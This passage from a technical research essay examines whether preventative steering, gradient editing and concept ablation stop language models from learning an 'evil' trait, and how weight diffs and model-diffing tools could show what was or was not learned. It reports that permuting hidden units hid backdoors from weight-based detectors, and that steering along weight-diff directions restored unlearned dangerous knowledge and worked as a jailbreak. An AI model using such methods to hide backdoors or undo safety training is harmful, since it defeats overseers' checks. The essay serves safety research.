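| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

When the directions are perpendicular, the projection measures the trait perfectly. Blocking and counteracting the trait then differ only in the strength of the intervention. At strength 1 the weights learn none of the trait, and at strength 2 they learn as much against it as they would otherwise have learned towards it.

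With overlapping directions, the projection misleads. At strength 1 the trait part is completely gone, yet the signal is still amplifying at 0.5, because learning the style also moves the activations along $v$. A researcher who raised the strength until the signal disappeared would stop at 1.5, where the weights already work against the trait. (The difference between the undefended and steered weights is $\varepsilon v$ in every row, whatever the overlap.)

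A negative overlap would have the opposite effect and could hide a real push towards the trait. If $b = 2$ and $u\cdot v = -0.5$, the projection without steering is zero even though $a$ is still 1. Something similar might explain sycophancy on Qwen2.5-7B, where the signal was slightly attenuating before training but the model learned the trait from the data anyway. This is a guess, because nobody has separated the two parts in real data.

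The example also assumes that the weights can produce a constant shift, although LoRA trains only matrices, whose output depends on their input. An update of the form $-\varepsilon v c^\top$ approximates one if some vector $c$ satisfies $c\cdot z_t \approx 1$ at every token, which is possible when the inputs share a large common component. This update has rank 1, so a steered model could counteract the vector using very little of a rank-64 adapter.

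### What a projection guarantees

Finding no update along the trait direction might seem to confirm that an intervention blocked the trait. With concept ablation fine-tuning, however, part of this result follows from arithmetic. Suppose training projects a unit vector $v$ out of the residual stream at the end of one layer, by replacing $h_t$ with $Ph_t$, where $P = I - vv^\top$. If $\tilde g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the projected activation, the gradient that returns through the projection is $P\tilde g_t$. The output matrix $W_d$ of that layer's MLP writes directly to this site, and its gradient satisfies

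$$v^\top \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_d} = \sum_t \big(v^\top P\,\tilde g_t\big)\, m_t^\top = 0$$

because $v^\top P = 0$. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes how this matrix writes along $v$. The same is true with LoRA, where $v^\top B$ starts at zero and stays there. The result would be zero for a random $v$ too, or for data that don't contain the trait, so it shows only that the projection code works.

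This guarantee covers only matrices that write before the projection and whose output no other module reads first. Modules between an earlier layer and the projection can read what that layer writes along $v$ and turn it into something outside the removed direction, so training can still teach the earlier layer to write along $v$. The same is true of the attention module in the projection's own layer, because the MLP reads its output before the projection. Layers after the projection can also learn to write along $v$. For all these other matrices, the presence or absence of an update along $v$ is a real finding.

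The optimiser can also move the weights along a direction when the gradient is perpendicular to it. AdamW divides each element of the gradient by a running estimate of that element's typical size, which can change the gradient's direction. On the first step, the estimate is the size of the current element, so the division leaves only the signs. The gradient $(3, -1, -2)$ is perpendicular to $(1,1,1)$, but its signs, $(1,-1,-1)$, have a cosine of $-1/3$ with $(1,1,1)$. Later steps distort the direction less, because the estimates average over many gradients.

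The same limit applies to methods that edit gradients for other purposes. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, train on one main objective while guaranteeing some progress on secondary ones, but their guarantee covers only the direction passed to the optimiser. An intervention that forces a component's sign is less exposed to this problem than one that sets the component to zero, because a clearly positive or negative component can keep its sign under some rescaling, while an exact zero usually becomes nonzero.

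Preventative steering has no such guarantee, because it removes nothing from the gradient. For a steered model, a component near zero or a negative component would therefore be informative. The activations of the steered evil model suggest a negative one.

### Forcing the sign of the gradient

The best evidence on the second link comes from experiments in which Grant and colleagues edited the gradient itself. At the output of each of the model's 28 layers, and at every token, they took the component of the negative activation gradient along a unit vector $v$,

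$$s_t = -g_t\cdot v$$

and replaced it during the backward pass. To attenuate, they changed $s_t$ to $-\lvert s_t\rvert$. To amplify, they changed it to $+\lvert s_t\rvert$, and to neutralise, they set it to zero. The rest of the gradient stayed the same, and so did the activations that the model computed on the way forward. They trained for one pass over the evil data, which took 147 updates, and repeated the experiment with preventative steering and with inoculation prompts in place.

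The table shows the evil score after training, with the model's coherence in brackets. The judge scored coherence from 0 to 100 based on whether an answer was well formed and fitted the question.

| Defence | Vector used for the edit | Gradient unedited | Attenuated | Amplified | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Evil | 90.0 (89.4) | 0.5 (81.8) | 96.1 (31.0) | 89.6 (89.5) |
| Steering | Evil | 23.6 (89.3) | 0.4 (90.9) | 91.5 (64.3) | 43.2 (88.7) |
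| Inoculation | Evil | 1.2 (97.6) | 0.1 (92.5) | 90.7 (44.1) | 1.1 (97.9) |
| None | Random | 90.0 (89.4) | 91.5 (88.3) | 91.8 (88.8) | 90.2 (89.1) |
| Steering | Random | 23.6 (89.3) | 31.0 (87.7) | 27.8 (89.9) | 20.8 (89.7) |
| Inoculation | Random | 1.2 (97.6) | 7.4 (97.1) | 2.0 (97.8) | 2.9 (97.9) |

In the undefended run, reversing the gradient's component along the evil direction $v$ prevented almost all of the trait. Removing that component lowered the trait score by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The model could therefore become evil without the push along $v$, even though this was the push that steering reversed.

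Editing gradients at every layer is unlikely to be enough by itself to disrupt learning of the trait. In the random-direction runs, no edit moved the undefended score by more than 1.8 points. The defended scores varied more, by up to 7.4 points, so small differences between them mean little. The published errors cover variation between answers, not between training runs.

### Why removing the push changes so little

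A training step can lose part of its gradient and still lower the loss. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, prove a simple version of this for a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that merely look risky. They find the few directions that dominate the weight gradients of harmful examples, and project these out of the gradients of the risky-looking harmless ones. If $g$ is now the gradient of the weights and $P$ projects onto the directions to be removed, a step along the rest changes the loss by

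$$\mathcal L\big(\theta - \eta(I-P)g\big) - \mathcal L(\theta) = -\eta\,\lVert (I-P)g\rVert^2 + O(\eta^2)$$

The loss still falls after one component of the gradient is removed, as long as some of the gradient remains. This result concerns weight gradients, but the same reasoning would apply if one could move the activations directly. For the evil data before training, the gradient's average cosine with the direction was 0.0122. A component of that size makes up about 0.015% of the gradient's squared length, so removing it leaves nearly all of the signal that makes the evil answers more likely.

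The trait may therefore use directions that the vector misses. But the neutralised model's activations could also have moved further along $v$ without a direct signal to do so. Changes that a layer learns in other directions alter the input to later layers, whose existing weights may then produce activations with a larger component along $v$.

The edit also acts only on the output of each whole layer, so the attention module can still learn to write along $v$ for the MLP in the same layer to read. AdamW can't restore a signal that it never receives, but it distorts the gradient's other components in a way that makes the update along $v$ nonzero. It is therefore hard to say that the weights learned nothing along $v$. Measuring the neutralised model's activations along $v$, and then suppressing that direction to see whether the evil answers stopped, would show whether the finished trait depends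 on it.

The simplest form of the gradient view still fails, because a defence can't work just by cancelling the gradient along the trait vector. Setting that gradient component to exactly zero at every token cancels it more completely than any vector or prompt does, and it left the trait intact.

### Why reversing it changes so much

Attenuation can enlarge the original push as well as reverse it. Suppose two tokens have components of $+3$ and $-2$ along the evil vector. Without intervention, they add up to a push of 1 towards evil. Attenuation flips the first and leaves the second unchanged, for a total of $-5$. Neutralisation gives 0 and amplification gives $+5$. The push under attenuation or amplification is five times as large as the natural one in this example, and it has the same sign at every token and every step.

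Such a push has no natural stopping point. In the linear example with perpendicular directions, let $w$ be the amount the weights have learned along $v$ and let $\tau$ measure training time. Ordinary training with a steering vector follows

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = (a - \varepsilon) - w$$

which slows down as $w$ approaches $a-\varepsilon$ and then stops. With forced attenuation and no vector, the equation becomes

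$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = -\lvert a - w\rvert, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = a\,(1 - e^{\tau})$$

As the weights move further from values that fit the data, the gradient update that would correct them grows larger. The edit reverses this update, so the weights move away even faster.

The real model behaved much like this when Grant and colleagues sustained the attenuation for three passes. The training loss fell to 2.03 about halfway through the first pass, then climbed to 7.61. The activations' projection onto the evil direction fell from −22.8 to −859.8, compared with −30.2 under ordinary steering. The final model had an evil score of zero because it produced only fragments of text, with a coherence of 0.0. Steering at a strength of 100 instead of 2 ended the same way, with a projection of −862.0, so the data cannot always stop the drift even when the gradient is left unedited.

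Forced amplification became unstable sooner than attenuation. Within a single pass, the undefended loss rose from its minimum of 2.03 to 3.29, and coherence fell to 31.0. The linear example doesn't explain why amplification did more damage early on.

Coherence was still 81.8 after one pass of attenuation, about 8 points below normal, so a collapsed model doesn't explain the low evil score. With the steering vector also in place, coherence was 90.9 and the evil score was 0.4. The lack of a push towards evil isn't enough to explain the low score either, because the neutralised run also lacked one and became evil. The attenuated run differed by adding a push against evil, so its training counteracted the trait.

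The linear example reproduces the whole pattern if we also assume that the trait depends on both directions and appears in full once the total reaches 1. Undefended training gives 1 along each direction, for a total of 2. Neutralising leaves 1 along $u$, which is enough for a full score. Attenuating makes the part along $v$ more and more negative until it outweighs the part along $u$. On this account, applying a counterforce along the trait direction works well even though the model can learn the trait without that direction.

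### Creating the trait from harmless data

Grant and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment to test whether a push along the evil vector is enough to produce the trait. Training on ordinary answers to the same questions left the model's evil score at 0.0. When they repeated the run with forced amplification, the score rose to 97.7. Coherence fell to 47.5, so the model was badly damaged, but its answers were evil and not just incoherent. Among checkpoints with a coherence of at least 20, the highest evil score was 98.4.

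Updates in the direction of the evil vector can therefore cause the trait without any evil text. This is better evidence for the second link than the amplified run on evil data, where the score was already 90.0 and had little room to rise.

Amplifying the gradient did not always determine what the weights learned. When the researchers amplified it on harmless data with the steering vector in place, the evil score did not exceed 1.0 at any sufficiently coherent checkpoint. With inoculation prompts, the score reached 73.6. On evil data, amplification completely overcame steering and produced a score of 91.5.

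This may be because the rest of the gradient still depended on the training data. Adding the evil vector pushes the model towards evil, so training on harmless answers strongly corrects for that push along every direction the edit leaves alone. Training on evil answers produces no such correction. Whatever the reason, the gradient along $v$ had the same forced sign in both cases and the outcomes were opposite, so the sign alone can't determine what the model learns.

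### What the edits show about the two defences

Inoculation prompting doesn't seem to depend on the gradient component along $v$. Removing that component only changed the evil score from 1.2 to 1.1. The prompts do bring the signal along $v$ close to zero, but the undefended run shows that a zero signal there doesn't protect the model, so the prompts must work by changing other parts of the gradient. Forced amplification did override the prompts, raising the score to 90.7, which is unsurprising because this defence applies little pressure against the trait.

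That test covers only one pass, after which the prompts still blocked nearly all of the trait, whereas the evil score had risen to 31.6 after three passes in the main experiment. The one-pass run also lowered its learning rate to zero by the end, so it differs from the first third of the longer run. The component could still affect the trait's slow return in later passes.

Steering's protection depends partly on the gradient component along the evil vector. Removing that component raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, a larger change than any random edit produced. Steering normally lowered the score by 66.4 points, and it still lowered it by 46.4 when the component was neutralised in both the defended and undefended runs. By that measure, about 30% of the protection depended on the component. This estimate is rough because the effects of different components need not add up, and it comes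 from one model and one steering strength.

The larger share is still unexplained. It could come from the rest of the gradient change, more than nine-tenths of which lies outside the evil axis, or from updates within each layer that the edit doesn't affect. In the second case, the weights would still be learning to offset the vector along $v$, and the 30% would understate how much of the defence lies along $v$.

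## Whether comparing the weights of two runs can isolate one difference

If a steered model learned to offset the evil vector, the offset must be somewhere in its weights. Those weights are easy to compare with the weights of an undefended run, but the comparison may not isolate the offset or show what else the vector prevented, because the vector causes a difference between the two runs whether or not the data contained a trait to prevent.

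### Measuring two weight diffs

Let $\Delta W_u$ be the weight diff of one matrix in the undefended run and $\Delta W_s$ the diff of the same matrix in the steered run. The simplest measure is size, usually the Frobenius norm $\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Treating each diff as one long list of numbers also gives a cosine between them:

$$\cos(\Delta W_u,\Delta W_s)=\frac{\langle \Delta W_u,\Delta W_s\rangle_F}{\lVert\Delta W_u\rVert_F\,\lVert\Delta W_s\rVert_F}$$

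A singular value decomposition splits a diff into ranked parts:

$$\Delta W=\sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k q_k^\top$$

Part $k$ responds to the input direction $q_k$ and writes the output direction $p_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. A researcher can then check which strong parts of one diff are missing from the other.

The size of a weight diff is a poor guide to what a model learned. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained some LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones, with all other settings the same. In a pilot with six adapters, a classifier that used only norms separated the two goals with an AUC of 0.275, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that used the distribution of the singular values separated them perfectly. In the larger experiment, the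 main axis of variation among the weight diffs separated the goals, and the second axis tracked the length of training. These are small samples from one model, but they suggest that norms mostly reflect how much training a model has had.

With LoRA, a researcher has to compare the products $BA$ and not the factors that training stores. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $G$,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A)=BA$$

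Doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$, for example, leaves the model exactly the same. Two runs can therefore have very different factors and identical updates. The full product is large, but Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, give a way to decompose it without computing it. They write $B=Q_BR_B$ and $A^\top=Q_AR_A$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so that

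$$BA=Q_B\,(R_BR_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top$$

The small $r\times r$ matrix in the middle has the same singular values as the whole product. The method also works for the difference between two LoRA updates, because that difference is itself a product of two thin matrices. The first is $B_u$ and $-B_s$ side by side, and the second is $A_u$ stacked on $A_s$, so the difference has rank at most $2r$.

Even the products can look misleadingly different if the runs began with different random values of $A$. Suppose the first gradient of a matrix is $p\,z^\top$, where $p$ is an output direction and $z$ is an input direction. With LoRA, the first plain gradient step is then proportional to $p\,(A^\top A z)^\top$. The vector $A^\top A z$ lies in the space spanned by the rows of $A$, which has 64 dimensions out of 3,584 in the setup of Grant and colleagues. Two random spaces of that size barely overlap, so the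 cosine between the two updates is only about $64/3584\approx 0.018$, even though both runs used the same data and both updates have the output direction $p$. Later steps also change $A$, so the cosine can rise during training. Still, a low cosine between a defended and an undefended run is evidence that they learned different things only if both started from the same $A$. Comparing the two diffs' outputs on the same inputs largely avoids the problem.

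Full networks have a similar ambiguity. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains that parameter symmetries can make models that behave alike look unrelated in weight space. For instance, reordering the hidden units of an MLP changes its matrices but not its output. Two fine-tunes of the same model mostly avoid this problem because their units start in the same order. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from their weight-based methods by permuting hidden units.

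To measure how much of a diff writes along the target direction $v$ (with length 1), a researcher can compute the share

$$\frac{\lVert v^\top\Delta W\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

For a random direction in 3,584 dimensions this averages $1/3584$, or about 0.03%, which provides a baseline. But the share has no sign, so an update that writes towards evil can have the same share as one that writes against it. The sign depends on the inputs. If a matrix's input changes from $z$ to $z'$ during fine-tuning, the change in what it writes is

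$$W'z'-Wz=\Delta W\,z'+W(z'-z)$$

The first term comes from the matrix's own update, and averaging $v^\top\Delta W z'$ over tokens shows whether that update pushes towards the trait or away from it. The second term comes from applying the old weights to a changed input, and inspecting $\Delta W$ would not reveal it.

Examining only output matrices can also miss compensation by layers after the steered one. These layers can learn to ignore the vector by changing how they read the residual stream, without changing what earlier layers write to it. For a matrix $W$ that reads from the residual stream, the relevant quantity is $\Delta W v$. If it equals $-Wv$, the vector has no direct effect on that matrix's output. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that training only the layers that read from the residual stream also hid backdoors from their weight-based methods.

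### What cancels in a linear model

In the linear example, the data require a shift of $a\,v+b\,u$, and a run steered at strength $\varepsilon$ learns $(a-\varepsilon)v+b\,u$. The table again uses $a=b=1$ and perpendicular $v$ and $u$.

| Run | Shift learned | Norm | Cosine with the undefended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | $v+u$ | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Undefended, stopped halfway | $0.5v+0.5u$ | 0.71 | 1.00 |
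| Steered, strength 1 | $u$ | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Steered, strength 2 | $-v+u$ | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| Steered, strength 3 | $-2v+u$ | 2.24 | −0.32 |

Here the cosine distinguishes steering from slower learning, because stopping early shrinks the diff without changing its direction. The norm is less useful, because at strength 2 the steered and undefended diffs have exactly the same norm, although one points towards the trait and the other away from it.

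Subtracting the steered run from the undefended one leaves $\varepsilon v$, a clean component along the trait direction. It is tempting to treat this as the trait that the vector kept out. But $a$ has dropped out of the result, so the same component would remain if the data had contained none of the trait. Repeating the pair of runs on clean data, where $a=0$, makes this visible:

| Data | No vector | With vector | Difference |
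|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | $a\,v+b\,u$ | $(a-\varepsilon)v+b\,u$ | $\varepsilon v$ |
| Clean | $b\,u$ | $-\varepsilon v+b\,u$ | $\varepsilon v$ |

The two-by-two contrast subtracts the second difference from the first. This isolates the part of the vector's effect that occurs only when the trait is in the data. In a linear model, the contrast is zero.

For the same reason, the weights can't show whether the vector blocked a trait or the model learned the trait and offset it. Suppose the steering strength $\varepsilon$ equals $a$, so the finished weights contain only $b\,u$. Either the vector supplied the trait and the weights never learned it, or the weights learned $a\,v$ from the data and $-a\,v$ in response to the vector. Both descriptions give the same matrix, so measuring it can't show which is right. Saved checkpoints don't help, because the amount learned along $v$ after training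 time $\tau$ is $(a-\varepsilon)(1-e^{-\tau})$, which again depends only on the difference between $a$ and $\varepsilon$.

The cancellation doesn't require the trait to be a constant shift. Suppose an update $M$ to a single matrix has to turn inputs $z_t$ into targets $y_t$, with the vector added to its output. The least-squares solution is

$$M_\varepsilon=M_0-\varepsilon\,v\,c^\top,\qquad c=\Big(\sum_t z_tz_t^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_t z_t$$

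where $M_0$ is the solution without steering. The steering term contains the inputs but not the targets, so it is the same for trait data and clean data with the same inputs. In a language model the inputs do differ, since each word of an answer becomes input for predicting the next one. Evil and ordinary answers to the same question would therefore give a somewhat different $c$, and a small nonzero contrast could come from this alone.

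### What nonlinearity could change

Real models aren't linear, which could make their weights more informative. Suppose the trait data require a total of at least 1 along $v$, the clean data require at most 0, and going further in the permitted direction neither helps nor hurts. A model that already gives evil words nearly all the probability is in roughly this position with evil data. Steering at strength 2 then meets the first requirement without any learning, and the weights end up with these amounts along $v$:

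| Data | No vector | With vector, strength 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The contrast is now −1. In this invented case the vector blocks the trait, and the weights show it, because the steered run stays at its starting point when trained on trait data but moves away from it when trained on clean data.

Grant and colleagues' main steered run looks more like the linear case. Its activations moved away from evil even though the training data were evil, so the vector did more than make learning unnecessary. The final score also barely depended on whether the model was evil to begin with, which fits the linear example, where training ends at the same point wherever it starts.

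Linearity fails at extreme strengths. In that study, undefended training raised the activations' projection onto the evil direction by 6.0 units, while training with steering at strength 2 lowered it by 7.4. A straight line through those two points falls by 6.7 units for each unit of strength.

| Steering strength | Change predicted by the line | Change measured |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −664 | −839 |
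| 500 | −3,344 | −959 |
| 1,000 | −6,694 | −533 |
| 5,000 | −33,494 | +55 |

These runs used an earlier version of the evil vector and produced only incoherent text, so they show only that the relationship stops being linear at some strength. Measuring the projection at several strengths between 0.5 and 9, on both evil and clean data, would show whether it is linear at the strengths developers would use.

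The weights may also be unable to offset a vector completely. Adila and colleagues found that training weights and steering vectors together beat the best result of either alone on real datasets, so each contributed something the other could not. Their vectors were adjusted during training, whereas preventative steering uses a fixed vector. But if the weights can't reproduce some part of a fixed vector, they can't fully cancel it either, and the finished model may not be a simple sum of the effects of the data and the vector.

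### Weight diffs with a known effect on behaviour

Subtracting one run from another works better when the two runs differ in the trait they learned. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger used this idea in 2025 to build trait directions in weight space, a method they call contrastive weight steering. They had a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asked for a trait and again under one that asked for its opposite. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers, with the system prompts removed, and subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. In the linear example this gives

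$$(a\,v+b\,u)-(-a\,v+b\,u)=2a\,v$$

Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels the style and format that both learned and leaves the trait. Subtracting a steered run from an undefended one instead cancels the trait and leaves the steering vector.

Adding such a direction to a model's weights changed its sycophancy, and the change generalized further beyond the training questions than the change from activation steering. Fierro and Roger also used the directions for monitoring. They measured the cosine between an "evil" weight direction and the weight diffs of other fine-tuned models, some of which had been trained on data that causes emergent misalignment. With a few exceptions, the cosine identified those models without any examples of them misbehaving. They did not apply the method to preventative steering, where it would at least show whether the steered run's weights moved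 toward or away from the trait direction.

These directions capture more than the intended trait. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which proposes editing only a selected circuit, re-implements weight steering for refusals. When both methods were set to refuse harmful requests equally often, weight steering almost always caused the model to refuse more harmless requests.

An analysis can also start from a diff without a trait in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, took the top 20 output directions from the diff of each attention and MLP output matrix, which gave 40 per layer. They recorded the range of cosines between these directions and a model's activations on ordinary user prompts, then flagged any later prompt that fell outside the range. Across nine backdoor setups, the method caught 93% to 100% of the prompts containing a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal ones.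 *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a wider range of detection rates for the same method, 56% to 100%. The useful direction isn't always near the top of the ranking. In one poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

Zhong and Raghunathan's most relevant result for steered models concerns unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge of a topic or an ability. By steering with directions from the weight diff, they partly restored dangerous knowledge in one such model. In another, trained to block harmful content, the same approach succeeded as a jailbreak 82.08% of the time. The diffs therefore contained components that suppressed an ability, and steering against them at least partly restored it. The same test might apply to a counteracting update in a steered model.

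Later work has extended the approach and shows how much it depends on references. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the directions into words, and in 11 of 12 settings their best method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten. For one backdoor, though, words about refusal looked like a detection, but checking the control model showed that they were not. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes another method, TRACE, which places an update between known harmful and harmless updates. It needed examples of backdoored updates to detect backdoors with triggers, and even then its average AUROC (the same kind of score as AUC) was 0.72.

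### Narrow and general solutions

An intervention may also redirect learning towards a different way of fitting the data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared two such solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To confine the problem to medicine, they added a KL penalty on changes to the model's predictions in other domains. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Mixing in good advice from other domains had not worked, because removing the general misalignment this way also removed nearly all of the bad medical advice.

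They trained a narrow and a general version of three kinds of update: a single added vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. They then scaled each update up and down and measured the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and typically did so at a smaller norm. To test stability, they mixed noise into the learned parameters $x$:

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,x+\kappa\,y$$

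where $y$ is perpendicular to $x$ and $\kappa$ sets the amount. At every noise level the narrow solution's loss rose more. When they removed the KL penalty and went on training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

A model that misbehaves everywhere fits the medical data better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions, which is odd. One possible reason is that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and the usual loss penalises rare failures heavily. As an invented example, suppose the general model always gives the target token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model that gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the other 5% has a higher average probability but also a higher loss, 0.83. The obvious objection is that language models rarely fail to recognise that a question is medical.

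If an intervention obstructs the general solution, training may settle on a narrow, less efficient one. The resulting weight diff should then be larger for the same training loss and lose its fit faster when a researcher adds noise. This is more likely with CAFT than with preventative steering, because CAFT puts more pressure on the model to find another solution. But preventative steering can also enlarge the diff, because the weights have to correct for any excess of the vector. A large diff could therefore mean either a narrow solution or compensation for the vector, and a return of the trait after further training without the intervention is ambiguous in the same way. Asking the model questions from the training domain is more informative, because a model with the narrow solution should still give bad answers there.

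Soligo and colleagues also found that some models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show. These models, trained with a weaker KL penalty, showed no general misalignment at first but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned parameters. With a stronger penalty, scaling did not produce general misalignment. Researchers could easily run the same test on a defended model by multiplying its whole weight diff by 1.5 or 2 and testing again for the trait.

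The same group had earlier found narrow and general misalignment in separate parts of a single diff. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice with nine rank-1 adapters, each of which multiplies a fixed output vector by one number that depends on the input. Nine numbers per token therefore determine everything the adapters add. When the researchers used these numbers to classify answers, two adapters appeared specific to bad medical answers, and six others mattered for misalignment in general. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this division, but the best classifier was only 69% accurate.

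An update can write almost nothing along the target direction and still work partly through it, so a projection onto that direction can badly understate the update. In a related experiment, a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause general misalignment, but its output vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction computed from activations at the same layer. Only 0.16% of the vector's squared length was therefore along that direction. Removing that component from the adapter still reduced misalignment by 30%, and removing the direction from the model's activations at that layer reduced it by 76%. Added separately, the two vectors also changed later activations in similar ways, with a cosine of 0.42. Paul reports similarly low alignment between weights and activations, at most 0.098, but that figure is less informative because Paul adapted only query and value matrices.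 Their outputs don't go directly into the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect alignment.

### Controls for a specific claim

A researcher needs more than one pair of runs to claim that a vector blocked the trait and nothing else. Undefended runs that differ only in random seed show how much the weights vary by chance, and a defended run has to differ from them by more than that. Most published comparisons lack this baseline. For example, in the capitals experiments that varied the type of prompt, Grant and colleagues trained each condition with a single seed. Seeds can also change behaviour a great deal, as they did in the inoculated models trained on the Hitler data.

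Adding a random vector of the same length shows what any disturbance of that size does to the weights, and training on clean data shows how the weights compensate when there is no trait to block. Researchers have used both controls with preventative steering, but to study behaviour, loss and gradients rather than weights. The clean answers need to match the trait answers in topic and in other features such as length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers evened out the response lengths. Its experiments also gave only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature, so defended runs may not all be missing the same component.

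One way to test whether steering only slows learning in general is to compare the steered run with an undefended run that was stopped early or slowed, so that both have learned the same amount of a harmless habit. Grant and colleagues matched steering and inoculation prompting to each other in this way, with writing in capital letters as the habit. Matching the steered run to an undefended checkpoint would require saving checkpoints often, because the undefended model had already reached an evil score of 93 and 98% capitals by the end of the first pass through the training data. The checkpoint that writes about half of its letters in capitals would come early in that pass. If its evil score were well above the steered model's, steering would have done more than slow learning. For CAFT, kh4dien and colleagues ran a rougher version of this control in their test with fewer training examples.

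Transplanting weights is the most direct test, though it is easy to do in a way that proves nothing. Let $D=\Delta W_u-\Delta W_s$ be the difference between the two runs. Adding all of $D$ to the steered model always restores the trait, because it simply rebuilds the undefended model:

$$W_s+D=W_u$$

A transplant is informative if it adds $D$ to a different model, such as the starting model or one steered on clean data, or if it adds only part of $D$, such as the component along $v$. If $D$ isolates the trait, the recipient should become evil without starting to write in capitals. That result still has to be compared with the effect of a $D$ taken from two runs on clean data, because in the linear example $D$ is $\varepsilon v$ and makes the starting model evil whether the runs used evil or clean data. The evidence for blocking is therefore any effect that the $D$ from evil data has and the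 $D$ from clean data lacks.

Grant and colleagues made the most detailed study of preventative steering, analysing behaviour, loss, gradients and activations but not weight diffs. Glass and colleagues measured weights but did not compare their edited models with ones that had learned the same behaviour through training alone. The missing experiments would need little compute, since one training run on the evil data takes about 15 minutes on a single H100 GPU. Training on evil and clean data, each with no vector, the evil vector and a random vector, would take 30 runs with five seeds per condition, or about seven and a half hours.

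## Whether model-diffing tools can show that something was not learned

Comparing the weights of two runs works best when a researcher already knows which direction to look for, whereas model-diffing tools list whatever changed. If a tool lists evil among the changes in an undefended model but not in a steered one, the steered model may never have learned the trait, or the tool may have missed it. How likely each explanation is depends on how often the tool misses a trait that is present, which hardly anyone has measured for the weak or conditional traits that an intervention might leave behind.

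Most of these tools examine activations or outputs, not weights, so they detect a weight change only if it affects those activations or outputs on the text the researcher chose. For example, a rank-1 update $\Delta W = p\,q^\top$ adds $p\,(q\cdot z)$ to the matrix's output for an input $z$. If $q\cdot z$ is zero throughout the chosen text, the update does not change the activations, however large it is.

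### Which two models to compare

A study of an intervention involves three models: the starting model, the undefended model and the defended model. The table shows what we can learn by comparing each pair in the linear example, where the data require a shift of $v+u$ and $v$ is the trait direction.

| Comparison | What it asks | Steering strength 1 | Steering strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended minus starting | What do the data teach? | $v+u$ | $v+u$ |
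| Defended minus starting | What did the defended run learn? | $u$ | $-v+u$ |
| Defended minus undefended | How do the two runs differ? | $-v$ | $-2v$ |

The last row has the same problem as subtracting the two runs' weights, because the trait direction appears whether the defended run learned nothing along $v$ or learned to oppose it. A comparison with the starting model avoids this, but its result also contains $u$, which is everything else learned from the data. A tool that ranks changes by size may list only $u$.

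For averages of activations or output scores over the same text, the second row is exactly the sum of the other two, so a researcher can calculate any one comparison from the other two. Ranked lists and learned features don't add this way, so a researcher using tools that produce them has to run every comparison separately.

The choice of reference model affects published results too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They compared some of these models with their direct ancestor and with a "sibling", a model given about the same amount of ordinary training without the habit. Two of their methods usually gave similar results with either reference, but a third, which translates activation differences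 into words, often gave very different ones. For a steered run, the equivalent of a sibling is an undefended run on clean data.

### A shared dictionary for two models

A crosscoder describes the activations of two models, A and B, with one list of features. For each piece of text $x$, an encoder computes a strength $f_j(x)\ge 0$ for every feature $j$, most of them zero. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and the crosscoder learns to reconstruct both sets of activations:

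$$\hat h^{A}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{A}+b^{A},\qquad \hat h^{B}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{B}+b^{B}$$

If $d_j^{A}$ has almost no length, feature $j$ seems to exist only in model B. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of evidence, which would be useful for studying a defended model, misleads in two ways. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer and counted a feature as chat-only if its direction was at most a fifth as long in the base model as in the chat model.

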